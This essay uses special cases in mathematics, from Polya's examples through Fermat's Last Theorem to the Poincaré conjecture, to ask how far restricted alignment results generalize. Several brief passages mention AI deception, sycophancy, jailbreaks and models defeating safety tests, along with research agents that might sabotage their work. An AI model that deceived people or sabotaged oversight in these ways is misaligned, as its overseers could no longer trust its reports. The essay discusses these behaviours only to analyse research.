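# When special cases lead to general solutions: lessons from mathematics and complexity theory for AI alignment

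## What a special case is and how it can help

A special case of a problem is a version of it with an added restriction. The restriction may apply to the instances (for example, only right-angled triangles), the solver, or the setting. The general problem lacks that restriction and is usually the one people want solved. Mathematicians and computer scientists turn to special cases mostly when they have failed to solve the general problem. *Solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, repeats this old advice, recommending setting all the parameters of a hard problem to zero, or all but one, and solving what remains.

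AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data and feedback, so nobody can tell in advance what a system will do in a new situation. Familiar failures include deception, sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). The general problem covers every situation a system may encounter, including those no one has thought to test. It remains unsolved, but researchers have a growing number of results that hold under some restriction.

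A recent example comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures that public benchmarks can measure. The best methods reduced the failures significantly. The improvement carried over to a benchmark not used in training, to audits over several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

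It is unclear whether this result is progress on the whole problem. It still held after its setting was enlarged three times, which is encouraging, but all of those tests concerned failures that somebody can already score, and using a larger model doesn't remove that restriction. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), much of alignment research involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so research can look compelling and still contain errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. Alignment researchers face some form of this question with almost every result, and mathematics has a much longer record of how such questions turn out.

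### Specialization

The mathematician George Polya gave the classic account of this practice in *How to solve it* (Polya, 2020), first published in 1945. He defines specialization as moving from a set of objects to a smaller set within it, perhaps to just one object. In one of his examples, two ships each hold a straight course at constant speed, and the problem is to find how close they come to each other. The positions and velocities can vary in so many ways that it is hard to see where to begin. But if one ship is at anchor, it is immediately clear that the shortest distance is the perpendicular from that ship to the other ship's line of travel.

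The case in which the second ship stands still is easy, and it helps solve the general problem because motion is relative. Subtracting the second ship's velocity from both ships brings the second ship to rest without changing the distance between them at any moment, so every instance of the general problem becomes an instance of the easy one. Polya calls the observation about relative motion a "supplementary remark" and attributes the success to it. The special case is less ambitious than the general problem and could not have yielded the answer without this remark.

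A theorem of Euclid works in the same way. Let A, B and C be three points on a circle with centre O. The angle BAC, with its corner on the circle, is an inscribed angle. The angle BOC, with its corner at the centre, is the central angle on the same arc. According to *Proposition 20* in Book III of the *Elements*, the central angle is double the inscribed angle.

In the special case, the side AC passes through the centre O. OA and OB are both radii, so the triangle OAB has two equal sides and therefore equal angles at A and B. The angle BOC is the triangle's exterior angle at O, so it equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, those at A and B. Since these are equal, BOC is twice the angle at A.

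In the general case, neither side of the angle BAC has to pass through the centre. The line from A through the centre meets the circle again at F. If the centre lies inside the angle BAC, this line divides the angle into two parts, BAF and FAC. Each has a side through the centre, so the special case applies to both. If the central angles BOF and FOC are 40 and 60 degrees, for example, the inscribed angles BAF and FAC are 20 and 30 degrees. Adding gives 100 degrees at the centre and 50 at the circumference, as the theorem requires. If the centre lies outside the angle, we subtract instead, which gives 60 − 40 = 20 degrees at the centre and 30 − 20 = 10 at the circumference.

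In later work Polya called this a leading special case, meaning one whose solution in effect solves the general problem. Such cases are more common than one might expect. *Inventor's Paradox*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, lists pairs of theorems that are equivalent even though one plainly generalizes the other. One pair is Rolle's theorem and the mean value theorem. By Rolle's theorem, a smooth curve that begins and ends at the same height is level somewhere in between. By the mean value theorem, any smooth curve is somewhere parallel to the straight line joining its ends. The mean value theorem follows from Rolle's if we subtract that line from the curve. The difference begins and ends at zero, so it is level somewhere, and there the original curve has the same slope as the line.

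### How a special case can help

In both the ships and the inscribed angle examples, the general problem reduces to the special case, meaning that solving the special case would also solve the general problem. This is the best outcome, because the special solution needs no changes and someone only has to find the observation that connects the two problems.

In other cases, the result doesn't generalize but the method does. For example, lines from one corner of a convex pentagon to the two corners not next to it cut the pentagon into three triangles, so its angles add up to 3 × 180 = 540 degrees. That total doesn't give the angle sum of a hexagon, but the same argument works for any number of sides. A convex polygon with n sides can be cut into n − 2 triangles, so its angles add up to (n − 2) × 180 degrees. Polya later called this kind of example a representative special case, and warned that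 it must have no convenient feature that the other cases lack.

A special case may supply only a tool. Polya sets the task of constructing a trapezoid from the lengths of its sides, where a and c are the parallel sides, a is the longer of them, and b and d are the slanting sides. If c shrinks to zero, the trapezoid becomes a triangle. This doesn't solve the problem directly, because the corresponding triangle in the original trapezoid, which a diagonal cuts off, has only two known sides. But it gives the solver the idea of constructing a triangle. Sliding one slanting side parallel to itself until it meets the end of the other forms a triangle with sides b, d and a − c, all of which are known. The solver can construct that triangle and then complete the parallelogram to get the trapezoid.

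A special case can also show that a conjecture is false, which ends the search. Let r be the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle, R the radius of the circle through its corners, and H its longest altitude. Polya tests the conjecture that r + R is always at most H. In an equilateral triangle, r is a third of H and R is two thirds, so r + R equals H. In a very narrow isosceles triangle, r is close to zero and R is about half of H, so the conjecture holds easily. It fails for very flat triangles. If two sides have length 2 and meet at 120 degrees, R alone is 2, while H is about 1.73.

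A general claim can hold in every case checked so far and still be refuted by the next one. Fermat observed that 2² + 1, 2⁴ + 1, 2⁸ + 1 and 2¹⁶ + 1 are all prime, and he was sure enough of the pattern to challenge other mathematicians to prove it. Euler found that the next number, 2³² + 1, is divisible by 641. Confirmed cases do make a conjecture more credible, and Polya points out that a case adds more credibility when it had a better chance of refuting the conjecture. He therefore recommends testing extreme cases.

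### Some terms from complexity theory

Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and other resources it takes to solve problems, has produced many special cases, along with unusually clear accounts of why some of them led no further. Its central question is P versus NP. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most the length of the input raised to some fixed power. Putting a list in alphabetical order, for example, can be done in polynomial time. For an input of length 100, a method whose number of steps is the square of the length takes 10,000 steps, while one whose number of steps is 2 to the power of the length takes more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

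NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is an example. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) illustrates the difference between finding and checking with two problems about networks of points joined by lines. An Eulerian path crosses every line exactly once, and there is a fast method for finding one. A Hamiltonian path visits every point exactly once. It is easy to check a proposed Hamiltonian path by following it and ticking off the points, but all known methods for finding one take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Every problem in P is also in NP. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most researchers expect that the answer is no.

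The P versus NP question has its own leading special cases. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast algorithm for one particular problem in NP would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP. Researchers have since found thousands of problems with the same property, including sudoku and the Hamiltonian path problem, and call them NP-complete. Settling the difficulty of any one of them would settle P versus NP.

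A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes on bits, and its size is the number of gates. For example, a circuit of size four can test whether exactly one of two bits A and B is 1 by computing A OR B and A AND B, reversing the second result with a NOT gate, and combining it with the first using another AND gate.

A lower bound is a proof that a task needs at least a certain amount of some resource. For example, a circuit built from two-input AND and OR gates needs at least seven gates to test whether eight bits are all 1. This is because each gate merges two wires into one, and eight wires have to be reduced to a single output. Lower bounds are usually much harder to prove than this, since they must rule out every possible smaller circuit. A proof that some problem in NP needs circuits of exponentially growing size would show that P and NP differ.

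An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly and correctly answers questions of one fixed type. *Why Computer Scientists Consult Oracles* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) gives the example "Is this number prime?" A program with that oracle could count the primes below 1,000 by asking about each number, without having a method for recognizing primes. Theorists use oracles to study how the relations between complexity classes would change if every computer had the same extra help. This work led to an early barrier theorem, a proof that no argument of a stated type can settle a given question. Oracle results apply to computers with this imaginary help, but some have led to advances that don't require an oracle. For example, an oracle result inspired Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers quickly.

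### What the restriction limits

The most common way to restrict a problem is to allow fewer instances of it. For example, the Hamiltonian path problem asks whether a path can visit every point in a network exactly once. It becomes easy if the network is a tree, which is a connected network with no closed loops. A tree with n points has n − 1 lines, and a path through n points also uses n − 1 lines, so the path would have to use every line in the tree. That is possible only if the tree is a single unbranched chain, so it is enough to check whether any point has more than two lines.

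Researchers can also keep all the instances and weaken the solver. For example, complexity theorists have proved lower bounds for circuits without NOT gates, hoping to extend them to stronger circuits later. Michael Sipser, who worked on restricted circuits in the 1980s, described this hope to Quanta Magazine as a "fantasy" in which researchers would use what they had learned to "work with fewer and fewer restrictions". In security and alignment, the weakened party is often an adversary. A safety test that works well on a model that doesn't try to defeat it may still fail on one that does.

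An added assumption takes some unproved statement for granted. Nearly all encryption on the Internet, for example, depends on the assumption that certain problems in NP are hard. Aaronson notes that this encryption would break if P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were efficient in practice. Whether an assumption strengthens or weakens an argument depends on the conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* assumes that AI agents do not sabotage the research they do, and argues that automated alignment could still fail. The assumption strengthens this conclusion, because if hidden errors are a danger with honest agents, allowing for dishonest ones will not remove that danger. The same assumption would have been a serious weakness if the paper had argued that automated alignment would succeed.

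Theorists sometimes assume that the solver has unlimited resources. This is a special case, because the result then holds only for solvers that nobody can build. With unlimited time, the Hamiltonian path problem is trivial, because one can try every route. Aaronson observes that a machine could likewise decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length by checking every candidate. Both procedures are correct, but neither gives any hint of how to solve the problem quickly.

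### Stepping stones and dead ends

A stepping stone is a restricted result that the general solution uses, whether as a lemma (a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one), as a method or as the target of a reduction. The image comes from Polya, who compares the ship problem to crossing a creek by a well-placed stone in the middle. A dead end is a restricted result whose method cannot be extended to the general problem. The obstacle is the step at which the method fails once the restriction is removed. This step is easy to find for Hamiltonian paths in trees. The argument depends on the path using every line, but in a network with loops a path can visit every point without using every line, so a branching point no longer settles whether such a path exists.

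A special case that never leads to a general solution may still be well worth solving. Anyone whose networks are trees has a complete and fast answer. Similarly, a training method that makes a model less sycophantic benefits the people who use that model, even if it never helps with failures that no benchmark can measure. The harm comes when people mistake such a result for a more general one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a scenario in which developers fail to align the next system but are confident that they have succeeded.

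Working on a special case also takes time away from the general problem. Researchers have to judge early which special cases deserve that time, so a test that worked before the general solution was known would be valuable. Polya thought that signs of progress are right more often than not, but he did not trust them in any single case. He had once abandoned a line of work because he saw too few of them, and someone who followed it a little further made an important discovery.

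## Fermat's Last Theorem: three special cases with three different fates

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. He added that he had a marvellous proof but that the margin was too narrow to contain it. Nobody has found a proof using methods he could have known, and the claim, now called Fermat's Last Theorem, remained open until 1995. Before then, mathematicians worked on three kinds of special case, and only the last led to the general theorem.

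To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it is enough to prove it for exponent 4 and for every odd prime, because a solution for any exponent gives a solution for each of its factors. For example, if a<sup>15</sup> + b<sup>15</sup> = c<sup>15</sup>, then a<sup>5</sup>, b<sup>5</sup> and c<sup>5</sup> solve the equation for exponent 3, since a<sup>15</sup> is the cube of a<sup>5</sup>. Every whole number greater than 2 has either an odd prime or 4 as a factor, because a number with no odd prime factor is a power of 2. This reduction takes a few lines, but it leaves infinitely many exponents to prove.

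### One exponent at a time

Fermat left a proof for exponent 4. It uses infinite descent, which turns any supposed solution into another with smaller positive integers. Repeating the step would give an endless decreasing sequence of positive integers, which is impossible. Euler dealt with exponent 3 in the eighteenth century, Dirichlet and Legendre with 5 in 1825, and Lamé with 7 in 1839.

These proofs did not yield a general method. Euler's argument uses numbers of the form u + v√−3. The proof for 5 follows the same pattern with √5, but its key step works only under an extra condition that Euler did not need. Exponent 7 was harder still. Dirichlet had proved only the case of exponent 14, which is a weaker result because a solution for 14 would give one for 7, but not the other way round.

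Later computer calculations covered many more exponents. *The irregular primes to 125000* (1978) verifies the theorem for all exponents up to 125,000, and *Irregular primes to one million* (1992) extends that range. In July 1993, Buhler, Crandall and colleagues confirmed the theorem for every prime exponent below four million in *Irregular Primes and Cyclotomic Invariants to Four Million*.

Checking prime exponents one at a time could not have proved the theorem by itself, because there are infinitely many primes. A proof for one prime also doesn't settle another, since neither prime divides the other and there is no known way to turn a solution for 11 into a solution for 7. The checks could have refuted the theorem by finding a counterexample, but they could have completed a proof only if someone had separately shown that no solution exists for exponents above some bound.

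### Regular primes

In 1847 Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved the theorem for all exponents at once. His idea was to factor the left-hand side. Let p be an odd prime and ω a complex number other than 1 whose p-th power is 1. Then, as Stanford University's *Fermat's Last Theorem* sets out, a solution of x<sup>p</sup> + y<sup>p</sup> = z<sup>p</sup> would give

(x + y)(x + ωy)(x + ω²y) … (x + ω<sup>p−1</sup>y) = z<sup>p</sup>.

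If two whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, each of them is a square, as in 4 × 9 = 36. The same holds for cubes and higher powers. Lamé wanted to conclude that each factor on the left is also a p-th power, apart from common factors that he could remove. But this conclusion depends on unique factorization, the fact that a whole number breaks up into primes in only one way. According to MathPages' *Kummer's Objection*, Joseph Liouville immediately pointed out that Lamé could not simply assume unique factorization for numbers built from ω.

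A smaller number system shows what can go wrong. Among the numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, we have

(2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) = 4 + 5 = 9 = 3².

The two factors on the left have no common factor except 1 and −1, and their product is a square, yet neither is a square. Squaring a + b√−5 gives 2ab as the coefficient of √−5, and 2ab is even, so it can't equal 1 or −1. So 9 has two different factorizations, and Lamé's step fails.

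Ernst Kummer already knew that Lamé's numbers have the same problem. Three years earlier he had shown that unique factorization fails for p = 23, as *failure of unique factorization* (2016) recounts. It holds for every prime up to 19. The prime exponents settled by hand, 3, 5 and 7, therefore shared a convenient feature that larger primes such as 23 lack. Polya warned against this kind of feature in a representative special case.

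Kummer added "ideal numbers" to the system to restore unique factorization. In the example above, the ideal numbers P and Q satisfy 3 = PQ, 2 + √−5 = P² and 2 − √−5 = Q², so both factorizations of 9 become P²Q². The factors 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 are squares, but possibly only of ideal numbers. To rescue Lamé's argument, Kummer had to show that an ideal number is an actual number whenever its p-th power is.

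This depends on the class number h, the number of classes of ideal numbers. If h is 1, every ideal number is an actual number and unique factorization holds. For any h, the h-th power of an ideal number is an actual number. Conrad's *Fermat's Last Theorem for Regular Primes* gives h = 3 for p = 23. Suppose J is an ideal number whose 23rd power is actual. Since h = 3, its cube is also actual, and so is its 24th power, which is the cube raised to the eighth power. Dividing the 24th power by the 23rd leaves J, so J is actual. Kummer's proof therefore works for 23, even though unique factorization fails there.

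The same reasoning works whenever p does not divide h, and such primes are called regular. For p = 37, however, the class number is also 37. The 37th power of every ideal number is therefore actual, so knowing that J³⁷ is actual does not show that J is. The other irregular primes below 100 are 59, where h = 3 × 59 × 233, and 67, where h = 67 × 12,739.

Kummer's theorem was a great advance on the earlier proofs because a single argument covers every regular prime. But the restriction to regular primes came from the method. Zeff, in *Kummer's approach*, describes them as a class that abstracts the key property the proof needs, and nothing connects them to the remaining exponents. There are infinitely many irregular primes. Judging by heuristics and tables, about 61% of primes should be regular, but Conrad lists even the existence of infinitely many regular primes as an open problem. Kummer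 and his successors developed additional tests for irregular primes, which have to be applied to each exponent separately. The computer searches used such tests, so work on the theorem went back to one exponent at a time.

Kummer's method for Fermat's Last Theorem stalled at the irregular primes, but his ideal numbers were useful far beyond the theorem. He came to the problem through his work on higher reciprocity laws, which concern when one number is a power modulo another. These laws were his main interest, according to Varma's *Kummer, Regular Primes, and Fermat's Last Theorem*. Richard Dedekind later reformulated the ideal numbers as "ideals", as Riehl explains in an account of Kummer's proof, and they became a basic tool of algebra. They also matter for the final proof of Fermat's theorem, part of which consists of solving a class number problem.

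### Semistable elliptic curves

The third special case belongs to a different conjecture, about elliptic curves. An elliptic curve over the rationals is a curve such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational and the cubic has no repeated root. For each prime q, one can count the solutions modulo q. Ribet's *Galois representations and modular forms* uses the curve y² + y = x³ − x² as an example. It has four solutions modulo each of 2, 3 and 5. Subtracting four from each prime gives −2, −1 and 1.

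The same numbers appear somewhere quite unexpected. Take X, multiply it by (1 − X<sup>m</sup>)²(1 − X<sup>11m</sup>)² for every positive integer m, and expand the product. The result begins

X − 2X² − X³ + 2X⁴ + X⁵ + …

The coefficients of X², X³ and X⁵ are −2, −1 and 1, and the agreement continues for every prime except 11. This series is a modular form, a function with a very large group of symmetries. Each modular form has a whole number called its level, which is 11 here. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way. Yutaka Taniyama suggested in 1955 that elliptic curves over the rationals might be modular, and Goro Shimura stated the conjecture in its present form in the early 1960s.

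Gerhard Frey connected this with Fermat in 1985. Suppose that a<sup>p</sup> + b<sup>p</sup> = c<sup>p</sup> for some prime p greater than 3, and that a, b and c have no common factor. Frey considered the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − a<sup>p</sup>)(x + b<sup>p</sup>).

The roots of the cubic are 0, a<sup>p</sup> and −b<sup>p</sup>, so they differ by a<sup>p</sup>, b<sup>p</sup> and a<sup>p</sup> + b<sup>p</sup> = c<sup>p</sup>. The discriminant, which measures how close the roots are to coinciding, is therefore a p-th power times a power of 2. This is very unusual, and Frey argued that such a curve could not be modular. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing from the argument, and Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986.

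Ribet assumed, for contradiction, that the Frey curve is modular. The level of the matching modular form is then the product of all the primes that divide abc. Because the discriminant is nearly a p-th power, Ribet could remove the odd primes from the level and obtain a new form whose coefficients agree with the curve's counts modulo p. If the primes dividing abc were 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the level would fall from 210 to 2. But no forms of the required kind exist at level 2. The Frey curve therefore cannot be modular, so if the modularity conjecture is true, Fermat's equation has no solution.

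Proving the conjecture for semistable elliptic curves is enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, because every Frey curve is semistable. Modulo some primes, an elliptic curve degenerates because roots of its cubic coincide. Roughly speaking, the curve is semistable if no prime makes all three roots coincide. For all three roots of the Frey curve to coincide modulo an odd prime, that prime would have to divide both a and b, which have no common factor. A suitable choice of a, b and c rules this out for the prime 2. *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) points out that Ribet's published corollary assumes modularity for all elliptic curves, although the semistable ones suffice.

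Shimura had proved another special case of the conjecture in 1971, for curves with complex multiplication, a kind of extra symmetry. Ribet regards that result as evidence for the full conjecture. It couldn't help prove Fermat's Last Theorem, however, because the Frey curves are semistable, and semistable curves over the rationals never have complex multiplication.

Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, recalls that he began work in the late summer of 1986, immediately after learning of Ribet's result. He therefore knew from the start that solving the special case would solve the general problem. Kummer had no such guarantee, because no theorem led from the regular primes to the irregular ones. But Ribet's result did not indicate that the semistable case was within reach. According to Wiles's Abel Prize citation (2016), the modularity conjecture was widely believed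 to be completely inaccessible at the time.

Wiles compared elliptic curves with modular forms first modulo 3, then modulo 9, 27 and so on. A theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell provided the first step for most of the curves he needed, and Wiles showed how to extend it to higher powers of 3. Where the first step failed, he used the prime 5 instead. He found a second curve that behaves like the original curve modulo 5 and that he had already shown to be modular, and started from that match.

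Wiles presented the proof in June 1993, but by the autumn it was clear that one step was incomplete. He repaired it in September 1994, while working with Richard Taylor, by returning to an approach he had put aside in 1991. Even with a proved reduction to work from, he had misjudged which method would work.

The reduction also did not guarantee that his method would extend to curves that are not semistable, but Wiles's paper gave other evidence that it would. His main theorem has several conditions, but he wrote that only one seemed essential to the method, namely that the match modulo the first prime already exists. The others included a restriction on how the curve behaves at the prime 3, which semistable curves satisfy automatically. He also wrote that the method seemed well suited to proving that all elliptic curves over the rationals are modular.

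He was right. Six years after the 1993 lectures, four mathematicians announced a proof for all of these curves, building on the work of Wiles and Taylor (Darmon, 2007, *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*). Breuil, Conrad and colleagues published it two years later in *On the modularity of elliptic curves over Q* (2001). Their subtitle, "Wild 3-adic exercises", refers to the difficult behaviour at 3 that Wiles had excluded. Mathematicians have since extended the method beyond the rationals. *On Fermat's Last Theorem over the Z₃-extension of Q and other fields* (2025) uses a theorem of Freitas, Le Hung and Siksek that, over any totally real number field, all but finitely many elliptic curves are modular, counting curves that are equivalent over a larger field as the same.

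The older special cases still play a small part in the finished proof. Ribet's argument requires a prime exponent greater than 3, so Fermat's proof for 4 and Euler's for 3 cover the rest. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that Claude proved several of the deep theorems, including Ribet's, only in the special cases that the argument needs. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a computer-checked mathematics blog, the main argument in this version works only for primes from 17 upwards. Kummer's theorem, which already had a Lean proof, covers the smaller odd primes, since the first irregular prime is 37.

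## The Poincaré conjecture: easier dimensions, Hamilton's special case and a false analogue

Wiles knew from Ribet's theorem that his special case would be enough. Nobody had such a guarantee for the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional spaces and stayed open for a century. By 1982 mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement in every other dimension, and Richard Hamilton had proved the three-dimensional one under an added assumption about curvature. Hamilton's result, rather than the proofs in other dimensions, led to the solution.

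### Poincaré's question

An ordinary sphere, such as the surface of the Earth, is the set of points in three-dimensional space at a fixed distance from a centre. The sphere itself is two-dimensional, because two coordinates fix a position on it. The three-sphere is its counterpart one dimension up, the set of points in four-dimensional space at a fixed distance from a centre.

Henri Poincaré wanted a way to recognize a three-sphere from the inside, however distorted it might be. His test uses loops (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2010). On a sphere, one can pull any loop of string back to its starting point, but on the surface of a doughnut, a loop around the hole gets stuck. A space is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Poincaré's 1904 conjecture is that every simply connected three-dimensional space that is finite in extent and has no edge is the same as the three-sphere,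 in the sense that one can match the points of the two spaces continuously in both directions. Stretching and bending therefore make no difference.

*Towards the Poincaré Conjecture and the Classification of 3-Manifolds* (Milnor, 2003) recounts that Poincaré's first version, from 1900, falsely claimed that a weaker test was enough. Roughly, that test requires only that every loop be the edge of some surface inside the space. Poincaré found a counterexample himself four years later. One can build it by gluing each face of a solid dodecahedron to the opposite face after a tenth of a full turn. Every loop in the resulting space is the edge of a surface, but some loops can't be shrunk to a point.

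### Why higher dimensions are easier

In 1961, Stephen Smale published a proof of the corresponding statement for spheres of dimension five or more. In higher dimensions, lower-dimensional spheres inside the space must be shrinkable to a point, as well as loops. For example, the pairs of points with one point from each of two ordinary spheres form a four-dimensional space in which every loop can be shrunk to a point. But neither of the two spheres can be, so the space is not a four-sphere.

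In its standard modern form, Smale's method divides a space into simple pieces called handles and cancels them in pairs until only two balls remain, glued together along their boundaries. Two handles cancel if a certain sphere belonging to one crosses a certain sphere belonging to the other exactly once. Algebra guarantees only that the crossings add up to one when each counts as +1 or −1 according to its direction, so there might be three crossings, two positive and one negative.

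The Whitney trick removes a positive and a negative crossing together. A path from one crossing to the other along the first sphere, returning along the second, forms a loop. Since the space is simply connected, the loop shrinks to a point, sweeping out a disk. Pushing the first sphere across this disk removes both crossings.

The trick fails if the disk crosses itself, because the push then creates new crossings. Whether one can avoid this depends on the dimension. In general, two objects of dimensions a and b in an n-dimensional space meet in a set of dimension a + b − n. Two lines in a plane meet in a point, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but two lines in ordinary space usually miss each other, since 1 + 1 − 3 is negative. A disk is two-dimensional, so it crosses itself in dimension 2 + 2 − n. For n = 5 this is −1, and a small nudge removes any crossing. For n = 4 it is 0, which means isolated points,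 and for n = 3 the disk can cross itself along whole curves that no nudge removes. (Smale's method applies the trick in slices one dimension lower than the space, so dimension five needs an extra step.)

Smale's proof does not extend to dimension four because the disks needed for the Whitney trick can cross themselves there. Michael Freedman found a way around this in 1982. Further disks can be used to remove the self-crossings, but these have crossings of their own, which require more disks, and so on without end. Freedman proved that this infinite construction still produces a disk that works for the Whitney trick, although the disk is continuous and not necessarily smooth. This left only dimension three, where neither Smale's method nor Freedman's worked.

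William Thurston proposed a more general conjecture, geometrization, which implies the Poincaré conjecture. It states that every three-dimensional space of this kind can be cut into pieces, each with one of eight standard geometries. Thurston proved it for a large class of spaces, but his methods did not apply to the three-sphere. Like Shimura's result on curves with complex multiplication, his proof was good evidence for the larger conjecture but did not cover the case that was needed.

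### Ricci flow and positive curvature

Hamilton's idea was to let a space change shape until it becomes easy to recognize. A metric g specifies the distances between nearby points in a space. The Ricci tensor R measures how the space curves in each direction, and it is positive where paths that start out parallel tend to converge, as lines of longitude do on their way from the equator to a pole. Hamilton's equation, the Ricci flow, is

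∂g<sub>ij</sub>/∂t = −2R<sub>ij</sub>.

The Ricci flow shrinks distances where the Ricci curvature is positive and stretches them where it is negative. Its equation resembles the heat equation, and it tends to even out curvature much as heat flow evens out temperature.

A round three-sphere is the simplest example. If its radius is r, its metric is r² times the metric of a sphere of radius 1. Its Ricci tensor is 2 times that same metric, whatever the radius. Substituting both into the equation shows that r² changes at the constant rate −4, so

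r² = r₀² − 4t,

where r₀ is the radius at the start. A sphere of radius 1 has radius ½ at t = 3/16 and vanishes at t = ¼. Small spheres are more strongly curved than large ones, and they shrink faster.

In 1982 Hamilton proved that something similar happens to any finite, edgeless three-dimensional space whose Ricci curvature is positive everywhere. The space becomes rounder as it shrinks to a point. If one rescales it to keep its volume constant, it approaches a shape with the same positive curvature everywhere. A simply connected space of that shape is a round three-sphere, so the Poincaré conjecture holds for every simply connected space that has a metric of positive Ricci curvature.

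The proof needs the Ricci curvature to be positive at the start. In dimension three, it then stays positive under the flow, and the curvatures in different directions become more nearly equal as they grow. Without this assumption, one part of the space can become extremely curved while the rest hardly changes.

Unlike Kummer's restriction to regular primes, which left out infinitely many exponents, Hamilton's assumption of positive Ricci curvature excluded none of the simply connected spaces in Poincaré's question. We now know that each of them is a three-sphere and therefore has a metric of positive Ricci curvature, namely the round one. But nobody knew how to find such a metric without first knowing that the space was a sphere. Proving the conjecture with the flow therefore meant starting from an arbitrary metric and dealing with whatever happened.

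### Singularities and collapse

A dumbbell-shaped space has two large round regions joined by a thin neck, and each cross-section of the neck is a small two-dimensional sphere. The squared radius r² of such a sphere falls at the rate 2, so a neck of radius 0.1 closes at about t = 0.005, while a round three-sphere of radius 1 would last until t = 0.25. The neck's curvature becomes infinite when the large regions have barely changed, and the equation cannot continue past that moment, which is called a singularity. According to Khan's *An Illustrated Introduction to the Ricci Flow* (2022), Hamilton understood singularities in which the whole space shrinks to a point, but not those in which it tears apart.

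Hamilton planned to cut the neck just before it closes, put a small cap on each end and restart the flow on the two pieces. He worked out this surgery in the 1990s for a class of four-dimensional spaces and hoped it would also work in dimension three without any assumption on curvature. But surgery requires knowing what singularities look like, so Hamilton studied them by magnifying the region around a singularity as it forms. He proved that the magnified regions approach a limiting shape, provided they do not collapse.

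A region collapses if it becomes very thin while its curvature stays moderate. For example, rolling a sheet of paper into a tube does not stretch the paper, so distances within its surface do not change, and the curvature determined by those distances remains zero however narrow the tube is. Bounds on curvature alone therefore do not rule out collapse, and Hamilton could not rule it out in general.

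By the late 1990s, the method had a proved special case, a plan for the general case and two known obstacles, but not everyone was convinced that it was the right method. When John Milnor surveyed the conjecture in 2000, it was unclear whether the conjecture was even true, and the Clay Mathematics Institute notes that he mentioned differential equations only in a later version of the survey.

Grigori Perelman removed both obstacles in three preprints. The first, *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications* (Perelman, 2002), introduces a quantity that starts at a finite value and never decreases under the flow. If a region collapsed within a finite time, this quantity would have to fall towards minus infinity, so no such collapse occurs. The argument works in every dimension and needs no assumption about curvature. Perelman wrote that it "removes the major stumbling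 block in Hamilton's approach to geometrization".

With collapse ruled out, Perelman could take Hamilton's limits and show that there are only a few kinds, which agree with what Hamilton had conjectured. He could then cut out the regions around them and continue the flow. The second preprint, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds*, followed in March 2003. Perelman proved that the flow never needs infinitely many surgeries in a finite time, as it would if the first came after 1 second, the next ½ second later, the next ¼ second after that, and so on, all within 2 seconds.

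The third preprint, from July 2003, shows that a simply connected space disappears completely in finite time. Tracing the process backwards shows that the original space consists of three-spheres joined by necks. Joining two three-spheres by a neck gives another three-sphere, so the original space is a three-sphere.

Perelman also proved Thurston's geometrization conjecture, but there he departed from Hamilton's plan because he could not confirm that the curvature stays bounded as Hamilton had hoped. He showed instead that the regions where the bound might fail are collapsed in a controlled way, which was enough for the proof. Hamilton's special case was a stepping stone to the Poincaré conjecture because its method worked in general once Perelman had dealt with the steps that failed.

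### The smooth version in dimension four

So far, two spaces have counted as the same if there is a continuous matching between them. The smooth version of the conjecture requires the matching to be smooth in both directions, so that calculus done on either space carries over to the other. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which matches the points of one line with those of another. The function and its inverse are both continuous, but the inverse, the cube root, has no derivative at zero because its tangent there is vertical. This matching is therefore not smooth, although y = x is a smooth matching between the same lines. An exotic sphere is a smooth space that has a continuous matching with the standard sphere but no smooth one.

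Exotic spheres can arise from the last step of Smale's method, which leaves two balls glued along their boundaries. To match the result with a standard sphere, one has to extend the gluing map from the boundary of a ball to its interior. Applying the same map at every distance from the centre always gives a continuous extension, but it is usually not smooth at the centre. Milnor discovered in 1956 that in dimension seven some gluing maps have no smooth extension. There are 28 smooth seven-spheres, including the standard one, if mirror images count as different.

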